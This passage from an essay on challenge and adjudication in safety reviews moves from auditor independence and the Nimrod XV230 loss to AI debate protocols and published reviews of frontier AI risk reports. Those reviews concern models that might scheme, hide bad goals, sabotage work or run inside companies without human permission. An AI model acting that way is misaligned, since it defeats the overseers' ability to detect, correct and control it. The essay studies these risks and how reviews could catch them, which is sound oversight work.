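At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must fund the audit. At AAL-1, auditors need only make standard disclosures of conflicts of interest, so independence rules are loosest where auditors rely most on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues accept that lighter audits need lighter rules, but a cheap audit by a friendly auditor may provide very little assurance.

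The best evidence on this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment that they reported in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

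The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the payment. The checks would also be hard to copy, because someone can measure a chimney again, but no instrument shows whether an auditor should have accepted an argument about an AI system. Random assignment and a common fund would be easier to adopt.

### Critics inside the company

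These remedies don't help with evidence that outsiders don't know to ask for, but an employee may know about it. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, argued that the cold could damage the rubber seals. Managers at NASA, Thiokol's customer, objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that they had to prove the launch was not safe. The engineers had the best information, but the burden of proof shifted to them because their employer needed its customer.

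SB 53 protects employees of AI developers who report a catastrophic danger only if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a programmer who stumbled on a rigged test might not qualify. Brundage and colleagues would add bounties at AAL-4 for people who reveal theft or undisclosed computing. Staff interviews begin at AAL-1 and may help more in ordinary cases, because an engineer who would never call a regulator may still answer a direct question truthfully.

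### When the challenger has the power

A regulator can also abuse its position. If it can refuse a licence without giving reasons, the developer doesn't know whether to fix the sensor, fix the motor or give up, and nobody can tell whether the regulator just dislikes the company. American agencies generally have to state their grounds briefly when they deny an application. A reason as short as "The tests do not represent home use" would be enough for the developer to act on. The regulator could also let the company correct factual errors in a draft, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for audits. Even then, a company that needs the same regulator's approval next year may not dare to contest a bad reason.

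Challengers without any official power can still wear a developer down with objections. Bloomfield and Rushby worry that too much caution leads developers to pad safety cases with evidence "just in case", and sometimes leads reviewers to reject good systems. In Governatori and colleagues' game, players can't stall indefinitely, because each move must reverse the result and use up some of the player's private rules. A safety review can't copy these rules exactly without making the assessor prove that the system is dangerous. It could instead allow only objections that, if correct, would leave the claim without adequate support.

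A competitor could still submit 500 objections that pass this test, especially now that language models can write them. The adjudicator can ask the objector to rank them and have the developer answer the top twenty first. If all twenty fail, the objector should have to explain why the rest deserve an answer. Ranking will miss some good objections, because a patients' group may not know which of its worries is the serious one. The adjudicator should therefore read the whole list before setting any of it aside.

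## Acceptance in a dialogue and the truth of the claim

Suppose the developer of the insulin pump has answered every objection and the assessor has no more to raise. The claim that fewer than one home-use dose in 100,000 exceeds maxDose now has *dialectical acceptance*, which means that it has survived the challenges made under the rules of the dialogue. This status is relative to the rules, the participants and the record. If a nurse had taken part, or the record had included the motor logs, the same claim about the same pump might not have gained acceptance.

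Some rules also require the challenger to concede the claim. Weaker rules, such as Prakken's, require only that no attack on the claim still stands, so a claim that nobody attacks is accepted as soon as its proponent makes it.

Acceptance does not make the claim true. How often the pump exceeds maxDose depends on the motor, the software and the patients, not on whether people at a meeting accepted the claim.

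Acceptance also does not mean that everyone has good reason to believe the claim, because that depends on each person's evidence. If the developer knows that the production motor sometimes keeps running after the stop signal and has not disclosed this, the assessor may reasonably believe the claim even though the developer, who won the argument, may not.

The licence is a separate matter again. A regulator can refuse a pump whose safety claim stands, because it does too little for patients.

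| | The system is safe enough | The system is not safe enough |
|---|---|---|
| Claim accepted | An insulin pump with a mechanical stop passes its review and harms nobody | Officials sign off the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft, and one of the aircraft burns |
| Claim not accepted | METR reviews a report on Claude Opus 4.6, believes its conclusion and finds its argument inadequate | Analysts find so many ways for an American missile defence system to launch by accident that testing stops |

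The pump is the only invented example. Opus 4.6 belongs in the left-hand column only if METR is right about it, and reviewers in general cannot tell which column applies to them.

### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire while flying over Helmand, Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. Fuel, probably from an overflow during air-to-air refuelling, had reached a very hot air pipe in the lower fuselage.

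The Nimrod's safety case was drawn up between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two phases, a Ministry of Defence project team completed the third, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry. The *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

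The fatal hazard was on the list as Hazard H73, which BAE Systems had left "Open" and "Unclassified". Of all the hazards, 40% were open and 30% were unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how much it had left undone.

The project team then had to deal with the open hazards. Yuan and Kelly reconstruct its reasoning about H73. In-service data showed a past rate of fuel leaks between one in a million and one in ten million. A rate that low counts as "Improbable", so the team reasoned that a future leak was improbable and classed the risk as "Tolerable". Yuan and Kelly list five questions to ask about an argument of this kind, and match each with a criticism from the inquiry or a fact about the aircraft.

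| Question | What it would have exposed |
|---|---|
| How good is the source? | The incident database might have missed minor leaks |
| Do other sources agree? | Maintenance staff thought leaks from fuel couplings were far more frequent than the data suggested |
| Does the number deserve the label? | Putting numbers on a risk does not replace engineering judgement |
| Will the future resemble the past? | A thing that has never happened can still happen |
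| Has anything changed? | Engineers had modified the aircraft for refuelling in flight |

QinetiQ's job was to ask questions like these, but it never clarified its role, sent a poorly briefed person to the critical handover meeting, and signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) adds that the signing took place during a PowerPoint session. The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home, had no part in the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed.

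Yuan and Kelly say only that the questions *might* have prevented the accident, while Haddon-Cave concludes that a competent safety case would have prevented it. According to Army Technology, Baber, who had led the project team, said that the hazard should have had a higher grade, which would have required further action. *DesCert*, a 2022 report on designing systems that are easier to certify, also cites complexity as a cause, and says that the safety case drew attention away from the simple requirement that fuel and ignition should not meet outside the combustion chamber.

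Under the weaker definition, the Nimrod's safety claim was accepted because nobody attacked it. Such acceptance is very weak evidence that the claim is true. Suppose 80% of the systems under review are safe enough. A good review passes 90% of the safe ones and 10% of the unsafe ones, so 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.02), or about 97%, of the systems it passes are safe. If the reviewers pass 60% of the unsafe ones instead, that share falls to 86%. If an adviser signs without reading, every system passes and the share is 80%, the same as before the review.

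### Believing the conclusion and not the argument

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Most of the company's autonomy tests had *saturated*, meaning the model scored too well for them to show its limits. The argument therefore rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

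In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), the evaluation group METR accepts the section's conclusion but rejects the argument for it.

The survey's lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 45% and someone who put it at 0.1% had to tick the same box, so even a unanimous result could not show that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%.

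Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to suspect strong pressure. But nobody asked the other 11 to reconsider, so the follow-up could correct errors in only one direction. One of the five never answered the question directly, and Anthropic had counted that person as a no. METR expected the company to correct this.

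The survey's wording was slanted in the same direction. Its title named the safety level it was meant to rule in or out, and the questions in the key table were about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their work, because of its own trials with software developers.

The argument was also missing two steps. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, assuming that a model would automate it before, say, biology. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it. Anthropic also tried to rule out only full automation, but research could still speed up enormously if models ran all the experiments and people merely chose the direction.

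METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. Private material from Anthropic helped, but METR still relied on outside evidence. It used its own evaluations of the model and the fact that nobody had credibly reported Opus 4.6 automating any important field in months of public use.

A lack of reports is good evidence only if people would have noticed and spoken up. They probably would have here, since a model that could do a whole field's research would be very valuable to its users. Timing is a bigger problem, because nobody had months of public experience with the model on the day Anthropic released it. This evidence can therefore support METR's belief in May but not Anthropic's decision in February.

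METR recorded separate verdicts on the rigour of the reasoning and on whether it agreed with the claim. For the main claim, it marked the reasoning "Significant issue(s)" and the claim "Agree". A single "accepted" box would have hidden this difference, and Anthropic could have quoted the agreement as an endorsement of its survey. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and METR wants future arrangements to allow redactions but no veto.

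### When everyone follows the rules

The Nimrod case is not quite a fair test of dialogue theory, because the people involved broke the rules. BAE Systems misled its customer, and QinetiQ didn't perform its role. The philosophers John Biro and Harvey Siegel have a harder example, in which everyone behaves well.

Two voters both believe that the most handsome candidate should win an election, but disagree about who that is. They discuss it by the rules of pragma-dialectics and agree on candidate C. Their agreement fully complies with those rules but is plainly irrational, because their shared premise is silly. Garssen and van Laar (2010) give this example in *A Pragma-Dialectical Response to Objectivist Epistemic Challenges*, along with a second version of the problem in which the parties share a bad rule of inference. Two engineers who both believed in the gambler's fallacy might agree that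 a pump that had failed repeatedly was due a run of successes.

The philosopher Christoph Lumer argues that because the rules are not tied to any standard of knowledge, the beliefs people come to share by following them may be false and unjustified.

According to Haddon-Cave, the people working on the Nimrod's safety case widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for thirty years. If BAE Systems and QinetiQ had shared that assumption as a starting point, neither would have had a reason to question it, even if both had followed every rule of critical discussion.

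Garssen and van Laar accept that the voters' discussion is reasonable, and defend the theory that allows it. They point out that people argue when they have no agreed test of what is true. A rule that allowed only true premises would leave open who decides which premises are true, and the parties would have to argue about that too. Anyone may challenge a starting point in a separate discussion, so none is permanently protected from criticism. They also deny that the theory is relativist, since the rules of discussion are the same for everyone and only the premises vary.

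They do not extend this freedom to rules of inference. The parties must agree on these rules, and the rules must also help to test the standpoint, a property called *problem validity*. An agreement reached using a rule without this property is at most a pseudo-resolution.

The reply rests on the pragma-dialectical view that arguing should expose mistakes, not supply foundations for beliefs. Pragma-dialecticians base this view on what the philosopher Hans Albert called the Münchhausen trilemma. When someone tries to justify every belief, the reasons either go on forever, stop at something taken on trust, or come round in a circle.

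Siegel and Biro (2010), in *The pragma-dialectician's dilemma*, answer that this concedes their original complaint, that a conclusion can be reasonable in the pragma-dialectical sense and patently unreasonable as a belief. In *Question of Truth*, David Botting also finds the defence unconvincing, observing that Garssen and van Laar put great effort into showing that their rules are norms, which nobody had denied. The dispute has continued with a further defence by Garssen (2023) and a reply by Siegel (2024), in *Arguing About Arguing With Arguments*.

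Biro and Siegel seem right that agreement on a premise does not show it is true. A patient can be injured because of a false premise that nobody in the room doubted. But their objection does not give a regulator a better rule, because nobody can follow "accept only true premises" without arguing about the premises. A regulator can bring in people who do not share the starting points. Some engineers at Kinloss, for example, could have said how often the couplings leaked.

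### What would tie winning to truth

If the players of a formal game make every attack that their record allows, the winning claim is justified by the record, as Prakken and colleagues proved for their security game. For the claim also to be true, the statements in the record must be true and the record must contain everything that matters. The Nimrod's safety case met neither condition, because it relied on a database that may have missed leaks and left out the maintainers' estimate.

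Assurance 2.0 requires more than a completed dialogue game, because a safety case must give *indefeasible* justification for deploying the system. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) defines this as justification so well supported, with reasonable objections so thoroughly answered, that the evaluators are confident "no credible doubts remain that could change the decision".

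They break the task into three parts. The argument must be sound, which is a yes-or-no matter. Its inner steps must be deductive, so any uncertainty has to appear explicitly as a premise or in the evidence, and the evidence must pass its own threshold. For the pump, the step from 400 tests to home use would become a premise that somebody has to defend. The developers must also look hard for defeaters and record how they dealt with each one.

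The third part concerns *residual doubts*, which are left unresolved at the end of a review and knowingly accepted. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is a system built to tolerate two faults. There is good evidence that this is enough for any expected mission, but a third fault is still possible. The evaluators estimate how likely it is and how bad it would be, then decide whether to accept the risk. The review ends with a "sentencing statement", in which the evaluators state their understanding of the system, their assessment of the case and their decision.

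In the theory of knowledge, a justification is usually called indefeasible if no fact, known or unknown, would overturn it. Bloomfield and Rushby's version depends on the evaluators' confidence, and confident evaluators can be wrong. Their standard would still have stopped the Nimrod's safety case at the handover, if the evaluators had read the reports, because nobody had yet decided whether the hazards that BAE Systems left open were acceptable. It might not have stopped the project team later, once the team had classed H73 as "Tolerable", because a confident team could have recorded the fire risk as a residual doubt.

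Reviewers of AI systems also have to distinguish accepted doubts from unfinished work, because a list of residual doubts is meaningful only when the rest of the argument is finished. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a safety case for the claim that a Google DeepMind model could not cause harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The reviewers found defeaters that showed the case was incomplete, and concluded that they could assess neither the residual risk nor their confidence in the claim. One of their counterexamples, the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, challenged the premise that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The relevant factors in that failure were privileged access and the breakdown of ordinary controls.

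### An honest debater before a limited judge

Both approaches assume that somebody finds the important objections. Researchers working on AI debate study when the rules alone could guarantee this. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge who could not work out the answer alone.

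Suppose a false conclusion rests on about 1,000 steps. The honest debater points to the half that contains the error, then to the quarter that contains it, and so on. After ten rounds, a single step is left for the judge to check.

A judge with a single adviser can reliably settle only questions whose answers have a proof short enough to check. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can in theory settle a much larger class, PSPACE, which contains every question a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took.

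The guarantee can fail if the honest debater cannot find the error. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described *obfuscated arguments*, which contain a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate. Suppose a developer argues that the pump's software cannot cause an overdose because none of its 1,000 modules can. The assessor has good reason to think that one of them is faulty, but cannot tell which. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) explains that in the classic form of debate, a debater who cannot identify a flaw in the other's argument loses, so a dishonest debater can use such arguments to force a draw.

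*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the rules so that a *prover* splits the conclusion into subclaims and an *estimator* gives each one a probability, instead of having to name the false one. If the assessor gives each of the 1,000 modules a 99.9% chance of being clean, and faults occur independently, the chance that all of them are clean is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. She can therefore reject the conclusion without knowing where the fault is. Roughly speaking, the prover then has to show that particular estimates are wrong, which it cannot do without knowing where the fault is.

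The paper proves that an honest prover who can split the problem into solvable parts in a *stable* way can always win. It also proves that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using about as much computation as the prover, even when the parts are obfuscated.

An argument is stable, roughly, if small changes in the estimates do not change the answer much. The argument from 1,000 modules is unstable, because raising each estimate from 99.9% to 99.99% moves the total from 37% to 90%. The protocol rejects arguments like this even when the conclusion is true, because it provides no way to distinguish true conclusions from false ones. A developer who fitted a mechanical stop could instead use two subclaims: that the stop never lets more than maxDose through, and that every pump has one. At 99.9% each, the total is 99.8%, and raising the estimates hardly changes it.

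Like a burden of proof on the developer, the protocol makes accepted claims more reliable but rejects some safe systems. That trade-off seems fair when the developer can often find a more stable argument by simplifying the design.

These theorems assume that players use their best strategies. A developer who trained a model through debate would still have to show that the training had worked, and a human assessor with 500 pages to read in three weeks would fall far short of the best strategy. Experiments so far are encouraging but limited. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two models argued for opposite answers to questions about a story that the judges had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, against 60% without the debate. But the judges could see which quotations from the story were genuine, while the Nimrod's reviewers had no comparable protection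 against an incomplete record.

### Reopening a closed review

In November 2004, after the first handover meetings, the hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thinks this should have been a "wake up call". Nobody treated it as a reason to re-examine the classification of H73, and XV230 flew for nearly two more years.

The clearest reason to reopen a review is an event that contradicts a premise. Another is a change in the system or its use, because the old acceptance concerned a different claim. *MASSC*, the manual on air system safety cases from Britain's Military Aviation Authority, requires operators to review the safety case of an in-service aircraft periodically and confirm that the arguments still hold as the context and the available technology change. Operators who use the same type of aircraft in different ways each need their own case. The manual also asks for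 independent assurance by people free of commercial pressure and pressure from rank, but lets operators choose how to arrange it.

It is less obvious whether to reopen a safety review when the evidence was available all along. English appeal courts usually refuse new evidence that a party could have found for the original trial with reasonable diligence, because litigation has to end and litigants should prepare properly. If an assessor discovers after the pump is licensed that its glucose sensor worked perfectly in all 400 tests, that rule would keep the review closed, since she could have read the logs earlier. But patients should not suffer for her oversight, so a safety review should reopen for any evidence that would have affected the decision, whoever missed it.

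Anthropic's next risk report, published in August 2026, shows a developer revising its own conclusions. According to the rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company kept the risk from automated research at "low" but with noticeably less conviction, because its best tests had saturated. It raised the risk from misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also revised an earlier judgement about chemical and biological weapons after disclosing that its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous material, had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. During that time, the accepted claim had relied on a flawed safeguard. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the report but had not done so.

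If anyone could reopen a review without giving a reason, a competitor could keep a rival's pump under review forever. The person who asks to reopen it should therefore have to say what has changed or what the first review missed, much as van Laar and Krabbe require of someone who doubts a statement that both sides had presumed. She should not have to show that the pump is unsafe. Once she gives a relevant reason, the developer again has the burden of persuasion. Evaluators can settle many cases in advance by writing, beside each residual doubt on their list, the observation that would reopen the review.

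Meanwhile the regulator has to decide whether patients keep their pumps. The consequences it must weigh have changed since the pump was licensed, because withdrawing it now would send thousands of people back to syringes at short notice. A doubt that would have been enough to refuse the licence may justify only a warning and a deadline for new tests, unless the possible harm is an overdose that patients could not detect in time.

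## Several parties and an adjudicator: frontier AI safety cases

When an adjudicator decides, the exchange becomes what Prakken calls conflict resolution, in which the outcome does not depend on what the two sides concede to each other.

The developer now has to convince the adjudicator rather than the assessor. Suppose the assessor has conceded that the 400 tests represent home use. The adjudicator has conceded nothing and can still ask about the sensor, so the developer needs premises that the adjudicator accepts. An assessor who rejects every answer can no longer block the pump if the adjudicator finds the answers good enough. But she can still block it by raising enough doubt to keep the claim below the adjudicator's standard of proof, even if the developer retracts nothing.

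The same arguments can therefore win before one adjudicator and lose before another. In the earlier example, the developer's case was strong enough for a regulator who requires clear and convincing evidence, but not for one who requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

An audience also tempts people to perform. The developer may gain more from making the assessor look pedantic than from answering her. An adjudicator can discourage this by asking each side to state the other's best point before replying to it.

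### Trials, licensing boards and company boards

| | Criminal trial | Reactor licensing board | Company's own board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who argues | Prosecution and defence | The company, NRC staff and objectors whose contentions the judges admit | Managers, often with no opponent |
| Who sets the standard of proof | The law | The law | The directors |
| What evidence the decider sees | Mostly what the two sides present | Mostly what the parties present on the admitted issues | Whatever the directors ask for |
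| What happens if nobody objects | The prosecution must still prove its case | NRC staff settle the issue outside the hearing | The proposal probably goes through |
| Whether the loser can appeal | A convicted defendant can, but the prosecution usually cannot appeal an acquittal | Yes, to the Commission and then the courts | Not normally |

A company's board can demand any of the company's documents and stop a project the same day. But the directors usually hear from managers who want approval, and owe their duties to the company rather than to everyone its product might hurt. They can also lower the standard of proof after hearing the evidence, which a judge cannot do.

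### Who does what at an AI company

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the company's first report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work or the wider world. Four people wrote it, two members of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed it internally, and METR reviewed it externally. The report describes this as practice for a time when the company's policy will require such a document. The exercise had a proponent and two sets of challengers but no adjudicator. According to Anthropic (2025), the report was not "load-bearing" under its policy because the model had not crossed the relevant threshold.

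When a decision does depend on the evidence, someone inside the company makes it. Before Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer had the final say on whether safeguards were adequate. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Google DeepMind's framework also leaves the decision to the company.

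Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. In April 2026 Anthropic authorised the Trust to request an outside review of any risk report, let it approve the choice of reviewers, and promised it regular briefings. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has separate sections on how the company selects reviewers, when they get access and what their reviews contain. The Trust's new powers affect who challenges a report, but they don't determine what happens if the challenger rejects it.

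Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, propose a fuller procedure, which they call the dialectical method:

0. The company picks authors from different professions. For a safety case about cyberattacks, these would include security experts, safety engineers and AI specialists.
1. The authors regularly attack their own argument. For example, they imagine that the safety case has failed and ask what the most likely reason was.
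2. The company appoints internal challengers, experts who did not help to write the case.
3. Outsiders such as evaluation groups, government agencies or independent researchers look for what everyone else missed.

After each round of criticism, the authors revise the safety case. They record any defeater that they cannot readily deal with as a residual doubt.

Barrett and colleagues expect safety case authors to be biased towards safety and challengers to be biased against it, and they think the two biases will largely cancel out. They compare this to a court, where nobody expects the defence lawyer to be impartial. But a court also has a judge, and opposite biases cancel only if the two sides are about equally strong and somebody neutral weighs their arguments. In this procedure, the authors themselves decide whether they have answered a defeater, so an objection that is fatal but hard to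 answer could end up on the list of residual doubts beside trivial ones.

The decision then goes to executives who may have little technical background. Barrett and colleagues recommend using pictures rather than text, where possible, to show them how confident they should be. This is sensible advice for busy readers, but an adjudicator who sees only the proponent's picture misses the challengers' objections, so the company could let the challengers draw a second one.

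### The reviews so far

The table lists the main published reviews of frontier AI safety arguments since late 2025, except for METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's argument about automated research.

| Subject and date | Reviewer | Access | Time | Exchange | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4, October 2025 | An internal team and METR | Unredacted report, internal material, one staff interview | About ten weeks for METR | Several revisions of both documents | Risk is very low, but parts of the argument are doubtful |
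| Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | METR | Unredacted report, answers to more than two dozen questions | Three weeks | One draft review, one revised report, one updated review | Risk is very low but not negligible, and several supporting claims are weak |
| Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, April 2026 | Six outsiders | Public documents | Three months, part-time | One response | The case is incomplete |
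| Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, May 2026 | METR | Internal models and non-public information | A one-month assessment window | A private report to each company, then a public one | Small unauthorised deployments are plausible, but highly robust ones are not |
| Anthropic's August 2026 report | A Claude model | Internal messages, documents and code | 24 minutes | None | Largely faithful, with three criticisms |

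METR received the unredacted draft of Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report on 20 August 2025. It then asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). One was that the company knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous abilities.

A checklist like this partly supplies the duty to disclose that persuasion dialogues lack. In such a dialogue, a pump developer can stay silent about the perfect sensor without lying. But a developer who signs the statement "we know of no reason why the tests would mislead you" is committed to a claim that a leaked log could show to be false.

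The checklist also produced new information. Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It had completed one interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. The public can see the questions but not Anthropic's answers.

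An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new. Bowman and colleagues did not accept every concern the two review teams raised. They thought more time would have resolved some of the disagreements, but they published anyway, with both reviews attached.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic shared on 11 February. METR sent back a draft review on 25 February, Anthropic revised its report by 3 March, and METR finished an updated review the next day. The revision led METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones. METR published both reviews and recommends the earlier one, which assesses the report as it first arrived. Publishing both is good practice, because readers who saw only the final version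 would not know how much the challenger had changed the report.

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but found significant problems with the reasoning behind three of the four general claims Anthropic based it on. One of these claims was that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's assessment, and METR gave its own view on this as "Uncertain".

Some of the exchange happened in private messages, where Anthropic's answers led METR to withdraw three issues and downgrade another. In one answer, Anthropic said that a test in its report had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse on it than reported. This answer, which METR would not have received from a written report without asking questions, made METR slightly less worried about that test and slightly more worried that the other experiments contained undetected errors.

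**Gemini 2.5 Pro.** The six reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* worked from published documents, each for about one day a week over three months, or roughly four person-months in all. Google DeepMind clarified the meaning of its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts, so that nobody would follow the most confident reviewer. Together, their lists already included many of the problems the team later analysed. The reviewers then built three counter-cases, arguing that the safety case did not justify relying on the company's tests, on human oversight, or on checks of the model without checks of the organisation that runs it.

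They also struggled to work out what the company was claiming. In the safety case's abstract, the model was "almost certainly incapable" of the harm in question, while in the diagram it "could not" cause severe harm, which is a stronger claim. The argument covered "internal deployment", which might mean use at Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether anyone had used the document to make a decision. The reviewers judged it by the standards of a real deployment decision, which is harsh if it was a research exercise. They praised the company for publishing it.

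Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission, and keep doing so. The companies saw a draft a week before publication and could remove their own confidential information, but they could not veto the public report.

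METR acknowledged that any company could have left this arrangement without a public announcement until it approved the use of its information. Four companies stayed until the end, but readers can't tell whether a fifth left. METR also acknowledged dropping some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

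**August 2026.** For its latest risk report, Anthropic had an instance of Claude Mythos 5 check whether the draft misrepresented or left out what the company knew. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the model first pointed out its own conflict of interest. It found the section it reviewed candid overall, but criticised one part as more reassuring than the full record supported. It also objected that a safeguard for keeping certain data out of training had repeatedly failed, and that Anthropic had removed all details of an incident that could have been described in abstract form. Anthropic called the criticisms fair, said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time, and published them with the report.

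Mowshowitz, who read all 186 pages, thinks the Trust should ask for an outside review next time. He complains that the report concedes versions of his objections in several places without changing its conclusions.

### What these exchanges lack

A dialogue needs enough moves for the arguments to develop. In the pump dialogue, the assessor's evidence that the motor kept running after the stop signal came out only at move 11, after the developer had switched to a new argument. The review of Google DeepMind's case stopped after the challengers' first response. If each further round also took four person-months, three rounds would take one person a year, while leading developers now release new models every few months.

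Reviews go much faster when the company cooperates. METR completed two rounds on Opus 4.6 in three weeks because Anthropic answered its questions. The reviewers of the Gemini case had to supply their own definition of severe harm and their own analysis of how harm might arise. They say that with closer contact with the company, they could have quickly rejected the case on grounds they found very early and asked for the missing material before going on.

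However, neither they nor anyone else outside the companies had the power to reject it. METR began its work on Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 after Anthropic had released them, and the Gemini review appeared about a year after the safety case. In its review of Opus 4.6, METR based some of its confidence on the public having used the model for weeks without a major incident. After release, a reviewer can still recommend improvements, but a refusal would mean recalling the model.

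Anthropic held most of the power in the Opus 4.6 review. Under the agreement, it could have vetoed METR's publication, while METR could not veto anything of Anthropic's. Anthropic did not use its veto, and METR rephrased only one minor point to protect confidential information.

Under Prakken's rule, a claim with an unanswered attack is out, and so is any argument that depends on it. Several of Anthropic's supporting claims still had unanswered attacks when the exchange ended. The conclusion survived because METR brought its own evidence, which made METR partly a proponent. Nobody then reviewed METR's argument, which is a gap even if the argument is good.

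Non-binding advice can still change things. Bowman and colleagues credit the reviews with leading Anthropic to revise its account of the threats substantially, and with supporting changes to how it trains its models. Many licensing hearings produce smaller results. But Anthropic had invited the criticism, and the arrangement provides no remedy when a company ignores it.

### When the challengers disagree

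The Next Web reports that in the August review, senior people at Anthropic argued both for and against raising the company's estimate of the risk from misaligned models. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose "low" because of the uncertainty.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, describes a wider disagreement. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies told her that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. Some insiders think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees fear that executives will put profits first. OpenAI replied that it has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back even to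 its own detriment.

Mills's sources are anonymous, and she gives no figure for how many employees share their view. But employees know much more about the unreleased models than any outside reviewer, and they disagree among themselves, so an adjudicator would want to hear the reasons on each side. Nobody has to answer an objection made in a newspaper story. Under the differing professional opinion procedure at America's nuclear regulator, an employee who disagrees with the agency's position files a written statement, a panel examines it, and a senior manager has to respond. An AI company could do the same and give the statements to its outside reviewers.

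Someone eventually has to combine the opinions into one decision. Voting is the obvious way, but the result can depend on what people vote on. Suppose three panel members review the pump, which is safe only if both the software and the motor are sound.

| Panel member | Is the software sound? | Is the motor sound? | Is the pump safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
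| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel approves the pump if it votes on each part, but refuses it if it votes on the pump as a whole. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, which arises in courts with several judges. For a safety claim, the panel should vote on the conclusion, since two of the three members believe that the pump has a dangerous fault. It should also publish the votes on the parts so that the developer knows what to fix.

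A simple majority vote also doesn't reflect how worried the minority is. Suppose seven experts judge a system for which the regulator requires a probability of safety above 0.999. Five put it at 0.9999 and two at 0.98. The system passes a majority vote by five to two, but it fails if the estimates are averaged, because the average is about 0.994. Averaging gives pessimists a lot of power, though, since a single expert at 0.98 could block the system. A dissenter with that much influence should have to give reasons that the others can examine.

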